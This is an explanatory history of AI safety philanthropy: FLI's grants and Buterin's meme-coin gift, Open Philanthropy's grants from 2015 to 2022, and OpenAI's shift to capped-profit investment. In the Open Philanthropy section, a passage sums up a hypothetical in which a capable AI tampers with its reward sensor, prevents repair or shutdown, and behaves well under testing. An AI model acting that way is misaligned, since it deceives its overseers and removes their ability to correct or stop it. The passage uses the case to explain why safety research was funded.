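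Paul Christiano proposed a system that would act as its human operator would have directed, without the operator supervising every decision. He then joined OpenAI and in 2017 led work on training AI systems from people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour, an approach that companies later used to train chatbots. The grant did not pay for that research, and at most it helped a talented person stay in the field at an early stage.

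Benya Fallenstein's project at MIRI used toy models to study how to align a superintelligent system, and was part of the mathematical research programme that mostly failed to impress Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016. Bostrom's centre, a joint venture between Oxford and Cambridge, worked on strategy and policy. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

Russell, Bostrom and MIRI all had other funding, so it is hard to say how much of this work would have happened without Musk's gift. The competition's clearest achievement was to make AI safety a subject that professors could apply for grants to study. Manuela Veloso and Tom Dietterich, respectively a past and the then-current president of the main American association for AI research, both won grants and publicly praised the programme.

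FLI held a second, smaller competition in 2018 and gave about $2m to ten projects on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks). Evans won again, as did Stefano Ermon of Stanford, who in his first project had looked for ways to guarantee the quality of an AI system's reasoning. Across the two rounds, FLI awarded about $9m of the $11m that Musk and Open Philanthropy had promised.

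The tax filings suggest that Musk paid in instalments. FLI received between $2.1m and $3.3m from all donors each year from 2015 to 2019, a total of $12.8m, and contributions fell to $481,825 in 2020. These totals are not enough to confirm that Musk paid the full $10m, because they don't identify the donors and some money may have gone to researchers without passing through FLI's accounts.

### How Buterin came to own half of a joke currency

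The next year FLI received almost 1,400 times as much. The money came from Shiba Inu (SHIB), a "meme coin" whose anonymous creator launched it as a joke about Dogecoin, which also began as a joke. The creator sent half of all the tokens to Buterin, since anyone can send tokens to a wallet whose address they know. DL News' *Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze* describes the transfer as a publicity ploy. Investors might take the coin more seriously if the co-founder of Ethereum appeared to own a lot of it.

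Buterin had sold unsolicited tokens before, but these were in a "cold" wallet, which he kept offline for security. To give them away safely, he bought a $200 laptop, set up a new wallet on it and moved about $1.3bn of his other holdings there first.

In May 2021 Buterin sent 50.7 trillion SHIB to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India. In the same week he gave ether to other charities, including MIRI. The largest of these ether gifts was 13,292 ether to GiveWell, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*.

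A few days later he destroyed 90 per cent of his remaining SHIB, more than 410 trillion tokens, by sending them to an address that nobody can use. He promised the last tenth to a charity that would also try to prevent large-scale loss of life, but "with a more long-term orientation", according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021). He had not yet chosen the charity. The last tenth was about 46 trillion tokens, worth roughly $740m at that day's price, which is consistent with FLI's $665m given how much the price moved from day to day.

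### Half a billion dollars each

Neither recipient could expect to sell at the quoted price. Nominal value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, but that price may come from a small trade, and there may be few buyers for trillions more tokens. Fortune (2021) put CryptoRelief's gift at more than $1bn and warned that its real value would depend on the market. Buterin was more pessimistic, saying on a podcast in June 2021 that "after you sell $1 million worth you're gonna crash it".

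The market was much deeper than that. CryptoRelief gave its tokens to Wintermute, a trading firm, which sold them in batches on several exchanges. DL News saw a receipt for proceeds of $463,898,925 in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.

The two charities each raised about $500m from SHIB, or roughly $1bn together, although some later accounts say only one of them did. FLI's filing for 2021 records $670.5m in contributions and a loss of $123.6m on the sale of assets. FLI had only $2.4m in assets at the end of 2020, so nearly all of that loss must have come from Buterin's tokens or from assets it bought with the proceeds. If the whole loss came from the tokens, FLI realised about $540m from them. FLI lost another $90m on asset sales in 2022, but even if those assets were leftover SHIB, the total would still be about $450m.

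### Where FLI's money went

FLI's net assets fell from $537m to less than $12m in one year. The table combines its tax filing for 2021 with the 2022 figures from its financial statements, leaving out a few small items.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions, 2021 | $670.5m |
| Loss on asset sales, 2021 | –$123.6m |
| Spending, 2021 | –$16.1m |
| **Net assets, end of 2021** | **$537.1m** |
| Grants to charitable organisations, 2022 | –$372.7m |
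| Investment losses, 2022 | –$150.8m |
| Programmes and administration, 2022 | –$6.3m |
| Dividends, interest and donations, 2022 | $4.4m |
| **Net assets, end of 2022** | **$11.6m** |

The $372.7m in grants is more than the whole field of AI safety received in 2022 by any of the usual estimates. The money almost certainly did not go to researchers. The statements do not name the recipients, but FLI's later finances suggest that they were organisations connected to FLI.

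FLI describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, a fund that a charity draws on over many years. The endowment does not appear on FLI's own balance sheet, which showed net assets of only $5.1m at the end of 2024. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page put that year's spending at about $17m and its income from individual and new donors at $85,000, with the endowment covering the difference. The tax filing for the same year lists $21.1m in "contributions". Most likely, a separate organisation holds the endowment and donates to FLI as needed. The filings also show that a related organisation has paid Tegmark's salary since 2023. Most of the $372.7m was therefore probably a transfer from FLI to its own endowment.

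The amount that reached alignment research was much smaller. In 2021 FLI announced a multi-year $25m grant programme on reducing existential risk. It included the Vitalik Buterin fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on such risks from AI. The doctoral fellowships cover tuition and, at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, pay $40,000 a year. Postdoctoral fellows receive $80,000. The money is useful to students who would otherwise depend on a supervisor's grants, but even dozens of fellows would cost only a few million dollars a year.

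FLI's accounts do not show how much of the $25m it had paid out by the end of 2022. Intellispect's summary of its filings lists 12 grants worth $13.9m between 2019 and 2021. FLI spent a total of only $1.7m in 2019 and 2020, so at least $12m of the grants must date from 2021, but some of that may have gone to work on other risks. Even if alignment researchers had received the full $25m by the end of 2022, that would have been less than 5 per cent of what FLI probably realised from the tokens, and a sixth of what it lost on investments in 2022.

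### The dispute of 2026

In March 2026 Buterin said that he had expected FLI to turn only $10m to $25m of the tokens into cash. His podcast remark from June 2021 supports this, since he predicted then that the price would collapse after the first million dollars. If he remembered his expectations correctly, he had meant to fund something about the size of the $25m grant programme, and most of the endowment was unintended.

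He also criticised FLI's turn to political work. FLI had become much better known for campaigning than for grants, particularly after its open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its best-paid employees in 2024 included directors of policy, US policy and communications. In 2025 it spent $46.2m, nearly three times its 2024 spending, according to its *Finances* page. Grants to other charities took $26.7m of this, media and outreach $5.8m, and contractors and professional fees $6.5m. The page does not separate research grants from grants for campaigning, so the political share could be from a modest part of the budget to most of it.

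FLI says that the gift was "unconditional" and that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. FLI said much the same on the page before the dispute. It also argues that the endowment lets it work without compromise. It refuses money from governments, large technology companies and anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, a policy that now covers Musk's AI company.

FLI is right about the terms of the gift. Buterin attached no conditions, and his private guess about the meme coin's price did not create any. He could have limited how fast FLI spent the money, as MIRI's anonymous cryptocurrency donor did in the same year, or restricted it to research, as Musk had. CryptoRelief, which was struggling to spend its share quickly, returned $100m to Buterin in 2022 so that he could distribute it himself. FLI kept its money and now uses the endowment to fund political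 work that Buterin opposes.

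## Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety, 2015–2022

Open Philanthropy awarded about $290m for AI safety from 2015 through 2022, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Less than half of the 2022 funding went to technical research on alignment, and almost as much went to policy work. The largest grant of the whole period was used to found a policy institute in Washington.

### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

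Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence that their work helped people. Moskovitz and Tuna set up Good Ventures in 2011 and soon began working with GiveWell. Their joint project, at first called GiveWell Labs, looked for causes where the evidence was weaker but the possible benefits were much larger. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became a separate organisation in 2017.

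Open Philanthropy began with brief studies of many possible causes. One of these, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was a "shallow investigation", meant to decide whether the subject deserved more research. In 2015, Open Philanthropy contributed to the Future of Life Institute's grants competition. The next year, Karnofsky announced in a longer post, with the same title as the investigation, that AI would be a major priority.

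Karnofsky's argument depended on "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of it within 20 years. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but very confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent. He expected AI to do more good than harm. He wanted to work on the dangers of misuse, for example by an authoritarian government, and of accidents, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. He gave unemployment a lower priority because it would probably come gradually and was already getting more attention.

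Karnofsky illustrated a possible accident with a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. The program learns whichever moves raise its score. A far more capable system working outside a game could find that the easiest way to raise its score is to tamper with the sensor that records it, and then to stop anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. It might behave well in every test because it had not yet learned enough to try this. Researchers would need a way to make the system pursue the real goal when it can observe only the score.

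Karnofsky's main doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance, because he expected AI methods to change so much that early technical research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind because the methods then in use might still matter if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and because he had come across more technical problems that seemed worth working on whatever the timing. Even if the research came to nothing, it would train people who could work on the problem later.

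Open Philanthropy tested these views on researchers it didn't already know well, particularly likely critics. It asked for 35 conversations and had 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Most of these researchers were broadly supportive but hadn't thought much about the subject. A few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined to talk, so the results justify less than the modest encouragement Open Philanthropy took from them. Karnofsky worried that his staff were in an "echo chamber" with their closest advisers and the effective altruism community.

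Karnofsky had enough money for grants, but few good ones were ready to make. Finding more would take a lot of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He decided to commit the time anyway.

### How a grant was made

Open Philanthropy usually recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays most of them. A staff member investigates a possible grant, often with help from technical advisers, and the organisation's leaders decide whether to recommend it. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed this process to give "major weight" to the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

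Letting individual programme officers choose grants suits a funder that can tolerate many failures, an approach that Karnofsky calls hits-based giving. A committee that required unanimity would reject most strange ideas, including some good ones. But a programme officer with a mistaken theory can spend a lot of money before anyone notices the mistake.

Open Philanthropy normally publishes a short description after making a grant. These descriptions are useful records of amounts and purposes, but they are not independent reviews. For example, staff at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the grant's investigator both read the page on a 2019 grant to BERI before publication, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*.

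Open Philanthropy sometimes held back part of the money it promised. It made part of a large award to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute conditional on the institute hiring enough suitable people. It had committed $12.25m when the description reproduced on Longterm Wiki was written. The award covered pandemics and broader research on humanity's future as well as AI, which is another reason totals for AI safety are hard to estimate.

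Very few people handled the technical grants. Daniel Dewey was the programme officer for AI risk for several years. Ajeya Cotra began making grants in November 2022, and in 2023 she was still the only staff member who worked mainly on funding technical research. Karnofsky's complaint about staff time therefore remained true long after Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority.

### The yearly totals

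Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's total at $336m, apparently through the end of 2023. Subtracting the $46m it gave that year leaves $290m. In the table below, the figures for 2016, 2017 and 2021 come from *A genealogy of AI safety* and the figure for 2022 from McAleese. The 2015 figure is the grant to the Future of Life Institute, and the row for 2018 to 2020 is the remainder of the $290m.

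| Year | AI safety grants | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2m | Future of Life Institute, $1.2m |
| 2016 | $6.6m | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $5.6m |
| 2017 | $43.2m | OpenAI, $30m |
| 2018–2020 | about $84m | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $55m |
| 2021 | $81.7m | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $38.9m |
| 2022 | about $73m | Deep learning alignment projects, $14.5m |

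The totals count each grant in the year Open Philanthropy awarded it, which can be years before the recipient spends the money. Spreading the OpenAI grant evenly over its intended three years would reduce the 2017 total from $43.2m to $23.2m and add $10m to each of the next two years. Similarly, a 2021 grant of $11m to the Center for Human-Compatible AI covered five years, or about $2.2m a year. The total may therefore fall from one year to the next only because several large recipients already had their money.

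Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI grants rose unevenly from 2015 to 2021. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants up to mid-2022, found an average increase of $9.3m a year after adjusting for inflation. With only seven years of data, chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about one time in nine. The size of individual grants showed no meaningful trend.

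Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to mid-2023 had a median of $265,000 and a mean of $1.7m, according to an earlier version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The mean was much higher because a few grants were very large. The grants database lists 47 awards under AI risk for 2022, worth $72.3m, and the three largest made up 53 per cent of the money.

### Alignment, policy and training

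The descriptions of those 47 grants make it possible to separate alignment research from the rest of AI safety.

| Purpose of the 2022 grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research, including computing | $32.1m | 44% |
| Policy, strategy and forecasting | $27.1m | 37% |
| Training, fellowships and other field-building | $7.9m | 11% |
| Center for AI Safety, which does several of these | $5.2m | 7% |

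Some of these classifications are debatable. The second row includes $13.3m for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on trends in AI and their effects, which is closer to economics than to policy. Doctoral fellowships are in the third row, although the students do research. Moving either would change the shares by several percentage points, but alignment research would not make up most of the total under any reasonable classification.

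The amounts can also change after the award. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the deep learning projects at $16.6m, about $2.1m more than the figure used here, probably because Open Philanthropy later added money.

These figures exclude about $72m that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2022 through a separate programme to grow the longtermist part of the effective altruism movement. The programme paid for student groups, scholarships, offices and summer schools. It also gave $2m to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and $4.5m to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a discussion site and offices that many alignment researchers use. An unknown but probably substantial part of this money helped to recruit people to AI safety. Counting all of it would double Open Philanthropy's AI safety total for 2022.

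The best example of policy funding is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which Open Philanthropy founded with $55m in 2019. It gave CSET another $38.9m in August 2021, almost half of that year's AI safety total. Much of CSET's work on security would be useful even if superintelligent machines never appeared. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* makes a similar point about its policy grants in general. Limited AI systems could contribute to a catastrophe if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of their nuclear command and this led to an accidental war.

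In 2016 Karnofsky was nervous about paying for this kind of work. He thought regulating AI at that time would probably be unhelpful, and that people paid to discuss misuse would have an incentive to attract attention and encourage regulation. But he also thought regulation might come too early anyway, and wanted credible experts who could say when it was a bad idea. CSET, an institute with close ties to government, fits that plan reasonably well. It received $93.9m, about a third of what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety in these years.

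### University researchers

Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to work on safety, and the easiest way to reach them was through universities. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.6m to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, so he could make safety research respectable in a way that a small nonprofit could not. That September, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described the centre as a research foothold for the field.

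In 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI with a five-year grant of $11m. It also gave BERI a two-year grant of $705,000 in 2019 and another $1.1m in 2022 to help the centre. The 2019 grant included a year's pay for machine learning researchers BERI hired to work with CHAI. This gave CHAI access to staff it might have struggled to hire through the university. Altogether, Open Philanthropy gave more than $18m to CHAI and to BERI's work for it.

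The doctoral fellowships spread much smaller amounts among more universities. The first class, in 2018, cost $1,245,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $2.3m each for 2019 and 2020, $1m for 2021 and $1.84m for 2022. The five classes together cost $8.7m, about 3 per cent of what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety by the end of 2022. The 2022 money supported 11 students for up to five years, or about $167,000 per student. Such fellowships are a cheap way to interest talented people in safety, but the fellows are free to leave the field.

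In 2021 Open Philanthropy held something closer to an ordinary research competition, asking for alignment projects that used deep learning, which the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition had largely missed. The topics were measuring the risks, better methods of training AI with human feedback, interpretability (studying what happens inside a trained model), and AI systems that tell the truth. The awards, made in April 2022, were the largest item in that year's total.

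The researchers Open Philanthropy supported that month included David Bau of Northeastern University, who studies how language models work internally. According to Open Philanthropy, it gave Northeastern a further $562,128 in November to support Bau's research over two years. Researchers like Bau already had university jobs and students, so a grant could fund more alignment research without requiring a new organisation.

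### Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center

Open Philanthropy also built up new organisations outside universities. It gave Redwood Research general support grants of $9.4m in November 2021 and $10.7m in August 2022. Much of the money paid for experiments. In one, Redwood's researchers trained a language model to avoid continuing a story with someone getting hurt, and asked contractors to find passages that would make it fail. Training the model on these failures increased the time that contractors without special tools needed to find a new one from 20 to 44 minutes. This was an improvement, but it fell short of the researchers' aim of a system that almost never failed.

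The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received much smaller grants, of $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25m that November. The second grant was for two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Paul Christiano, who had been one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, founded ARC after leaving OpenAI. Its early work was mostly theoretical and included the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when a false answer would please people more.

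Other recipients besides Christiano had a history at Open Philanthropy. Jacob Steinhardt, another former adviser, received $100,000 for alignment research in November 2022, and Dewey, the former programme officer, received $175,000 for alignment projects that August. In a field this small, the best candidates might well be people the funder already knows. But a funder that mostly trusted its friends would make similar grants, which was part of what Karnofsky had worried about in 2016.

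### The problem of being the main donor

Open Philanthropy was generally reluctant to supply more than half of an organisation's budget. A charity that depends on one donor may have to close if the donor changes its mind, and nobody else with money at stake is checking its work. Staff who are afraid of displeasing their main donor also give it worse information about its grants. Open Philanthropy followed this rule with MIRI in 2017, but by 2020 it was providing well over half of MIRI's contributions.

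ARC fits the rule best. In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded it $2.2m and Open Philanthropy awarded it $1.5m. Open Philanthropy therefore gave 41 per cent of the two funders' total, or less if only half of its two-year grant counts towards that year.

Redwood, by contrast, received far more from Open Philanthropy in 2022 ($10.7m) than from the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($1.3m). Even if Open Philanthropy's grant was meant to last two years, it made up about 81 per cent of the two funders' money for the year. Including other donors would lower this share, but they would have had to give more than $4m for it to fall below half.

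CSET and CHAI could hardly have followed the limit at the start, because a centre created by a founding grant has no other donors yet and few others funded the subject. The limit is a problem for any funder that looks for neglected causes, since never giving more than everyone else combined means it can give the least to the most neglected ones. If Open Philanthropy had only matched the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to Redwood in 2022, Redwood would have received about $2.5m from the two of them instead of $12m. Open Philanthropy seems to have treated the limit as an aim for established charities and ignored it when it wanted something to grow quickly. That was defensible, but it left researchers heavily dependent on one funder, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

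Open Philanthropy sometimes tried to bring in other donors. The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to be more independent of Open Philanthropy, which in 2023 offered the fund $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5m, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023). The offer gave small donors a good reason to contribute, but Open Philanthropy would still provide two-thirds of the matched money, a larger share than it had supplied in 2022.

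Ending support for a grantee is also difficult. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2m in 2022 and $4m in 2023, followed by a final "exit grant" of $1.9m, enough for about a year's operating costs. A year is a fair amount of time to look for other donors, but there may not be any.

### After 2022

Open Philanthropy renewed its grants to CHAI, CSET, Redwood and ARC, which suggests that it was satisfied with them but is weak evidence that the research succeeded. When one funder provides most of a budget, refusing to renew could force the organisation to close, so the funder may continue even if it is only mildly pleased with the results.

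Tuna, a co-founder, told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that she regretted the delay in Open Philanthropy's work on lead poisoning. The organisation identified the problem in 2019 but waited for more data, and children were harmed in the meantime. It acted sooner on AI, committing its senior staff in 2016, before it had many grants to make or much evidence that they would help. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, its spending on AI safety fell to $46m in 2023 and rose to $63.6m in 2024, which was still below its 2021 level.

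Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The new name reflects its plan to advise more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. It still chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025).

Open Philanthropy's public grants for AI safety in 2025 came to about $400m, more than the total for 2015 to 2022. The 226 grants averaged about $1.8m, close to the earlier average. Part of the increase may come from a broader definition, because the figure includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The figure could also be too low, because some grants are never published and others appear late. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) estimated that the public database might be missing up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks.

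By 2026 about 70 people at Coefficient Giving worked on AI safety, and its spending was on course to reach roughly $1bn that year. Kairos, which recruits and trains people for the field, announced that it had raised $50m from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, more than Open Philanthropy gave to all of AI safety in 2023.

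## OpenAI: from donations to investors, 2015–2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1bn in pledges. It received about $133m in donations from 2016 to 2020, roughly half from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. In 2019 it created a company that could pay profits to investors. Microsoft agreed to invest $1bn that July, more than seven times what donors gave from 2016 to 2020.

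Most of the organisations these donors supported studied the risks of advanced AI, but OpenAI was trying to build it. Although it employed some of the best-known alignment researchers, most of its work went into making AI more capable. A donation to OpenAI therefore helped pay for both alignment research and the progress that made such research urgent.

### The pledges and the gifts

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI because they wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence, according to a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). They agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to try to release its technology openly "when applicable",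 which left it a lot of discretion.

In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) traces the $1bn figure to a proposal by Musk and gives the $133.2m total for 2016 to 2020, taken from its tax returns. Donors had therefore paid about 13 per cent of the announced $1bn. OpenAI said at its launch that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1bn in the next few years, so the shortfall was not necessarily a broken promise.

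Musk gave about $38m. He paid $5m a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7m towards the rent on OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. The $38m figure comes from payment records that both sides accepted, so it is more reliable than the figure of around $45m in Fortune (2025). If the tax returns include all of his gifts, Musk supplied 29 per cent of OpenAI's donations. Open Philanthropy's $30m was another 23 per cent.

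Musk gave to OpenAI through intermediaries, which became important when he later sued OpenAI. YC.org, a charity linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator, passed on his first gifts while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and recommends which charity should receive the money, but the fund legally owns it.

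### Open Philanthropy's $30m

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a different arrangement, which it describes in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). In March 2017 it recommended general support of $10m a year for three years. Under the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

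Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Such a laboratory could offer alignment researchers good jobs, make their subject respectable, and influence policy if transformative AI seemed near.

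The grant was 60 times the size of the one MIRI had received the year before, and Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised. It argued that safety work would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would help it respond to whatever happened. Because OpenAI had other large donors, Open Philanthropy was less worried than usual that the organisation would depend on its funding.

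The prediction about OpenAI's importance was a good one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and few organisations have had more influence on the development of AI since. But the plan was also to change what OpenAI did.

The two organisations had disagreed about openness. OpenAI had launched with the idea that spreading AI widely would make it safer, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had said it expected to keep some technology private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

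Open Philanthropy and OpenAI also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. When it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading candidates, it relied heavily on its technical advisers, at least two of whom were OpenAI employees and therefore not independent, though they may well have been right.

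### The price of a board seat

Some people thought that Open Philanthropy had got its board seat cheaply, since $30m was only 3 per cent of $1bn. Ben Hoffman (2017) argued the opposite in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. If the money meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Hoffman worried that people later deciding where to give or work would see the main funder of AI safety supporting both OpenAI and its potential critics, with nobody objecting. They might mistake this for a consensus that OpenAI was good for safety.

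One reader replied that OpenAI had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed Open Philanthropy's approval. Another pointed out that pledges are different from money in the bank, and that $30m might be a large part of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman answered that this would make the grant worse, because it would substantially expand an organisation he believed was increasing the danger from AI.

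According to the tax returns, the grant made up 23 per cent of OpenAI's donations over five years, so the 3 per cent figure was badly misleading. This weakens the defence that OpenAI did not need the money, and makes Hoffman's second objection more important than his first.

How much the grant sped OpenAI up depends on what would have replaced it. One defender of the grant, who had looked at correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought it most likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019. Another possibility was that the original donors would have given more. An earlier shortfall seems more likely, since Musk stopped his quarterly payments in 2017 and most of the $1bn never arrived. If so, Open Philanthropy may have helped OpenAI remain a pure nonprofit for longer.

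A critic in the same debate compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1m and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough big enough to attract investors. OpenAI's chance of at least one breakthrough would then be about 64 per cent with $103m and 74 per cent with $133m. The defender objected that investors will invest on smaller signs of progress, particularly from a team with a strong reputation. That is usually true of technology companies, and it suggests that the grant made less difference than the urn comparison would imply.

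The endorsement may have had a larger effect than the money. One supporter of the grant guessed that people motivated by effective altruism who went to work at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years. The supporter thought that the grant had caused only a few of them to work there, and that the influence it bought on safety was worth more than the acceleration. The guess is very rough, but if it is even partly right, Hoffman was right to consider more than the money.

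### What the seat changed

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He intended to argue for more alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy said it would ask each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to its own thinking or to OpenAI's activities, and would review the grant in more depth after three years.

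There is little public evidence on that question. The defender who talked to Karnofsky says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. This is believable, but it would be true of almost any conscientious director, and the defender does not identify a decision that would have gone differently without him.

OpenAI did important alignment research in these years, including the 2017 work on training AI systems from people's comparisons. But Christiano and Amodei, who worked on it, had joined OpenAI before Karnofsky became a director, so little of the credit can go to his board seat. Karnofsky was also on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit company, and he may have helped design the safeguards, but the board's discussions were private.

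Karnofsky has since defended the grant. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but said OpenAI probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also treated the case for the grant as separate from the case for OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. He left the board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left to co-found a rival, Anthropic.

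### Why OpenAI turned to investors

During 2017 OpenAI's founders became convinced that donors would never give enough to build artificial general intelligence. Training a neural network takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised processors, and larger networks trained for longer were producing better results. OpenAI received an average of about $27m a year in donations, while DeepMind could use Google's money and computers.

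The founders could not agree on a solution. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as "its cash cow". The others seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. In September Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

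Brockman also reassured Musk, but his private notes from that November express more doubt. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, since "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) The judge in Musk's lawsuit thought one could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive, though no court has decided that they were.

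Musk left the board in February 2018. He continued to pay the rent, and nearly $10m of his $38m came after his departure.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP. It moved all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the company. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla led the first round of investment. The donors who had paid for the early research received no shares. Musk asked Altman to state publicly that Musk had no financial interest in the company.

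Under the terms of its investment, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for OpenAI and become its only supplier of cloud computing. Microsoft also received the exclusive right to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model openly. When Altman described an earlier commercial plan in 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

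If donors had paid the full amount OpenAI announced in 2015, they would have matched Microsoft's first $1bn. By January 2023, Microsoft had agreed to invest another $12bn, which donors could not easily have matched. The $12bn was about 40 times what Open Philanthropy awarded to the whole field of AI safety from 2015 through 2022.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI limited how much each investor could earn. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in. Microsoft's limit in 2019 was 20 times its $1bn investment, or $20bn. Once investors and employees had reached their limits, the remaining profit would go to the nonprofit.

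Suppose ordinary shares would have given Microsoft 5 per cent of OpenAI's profits (an invented figure). If OpenAI's lifetime profits were $100bn, Microsoft would receive $5bn with or without the cap. If they were $1tn, Microsoft would receive $50bn from ordinary shares but only $20bn under the cap.

The overall cap was "north of $250 billion", according to testimony quoted in the order on FindLaw. If it were exactly $250bn, the nonprofit would get nothing from the first $250bn of profit, but $750bn if profits reached $1tn. The cap would therefore matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, and otherwise investors would do about as well as in a normal company. The founders had profits of that size in mind because they thought artificial general intelligence might create wealth on that scale.

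Microsoft's later deals had lower limits relative to the money it put in, but the last one could grow.

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1bn | $20bn | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2bn | $12bn | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10bn | $60bn at first | 6 at first |

The limit on the 2023 investment was to rise by 20 per cent a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded, it would reach $258bn in January 2032, more than the minimum figure for the original cap on the entire company. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Musk argued this deal removed the profit caps. The deal did not strictly remove them, but a limit that grows so quickly may never affect anyone.

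### What the nonprofit controlled

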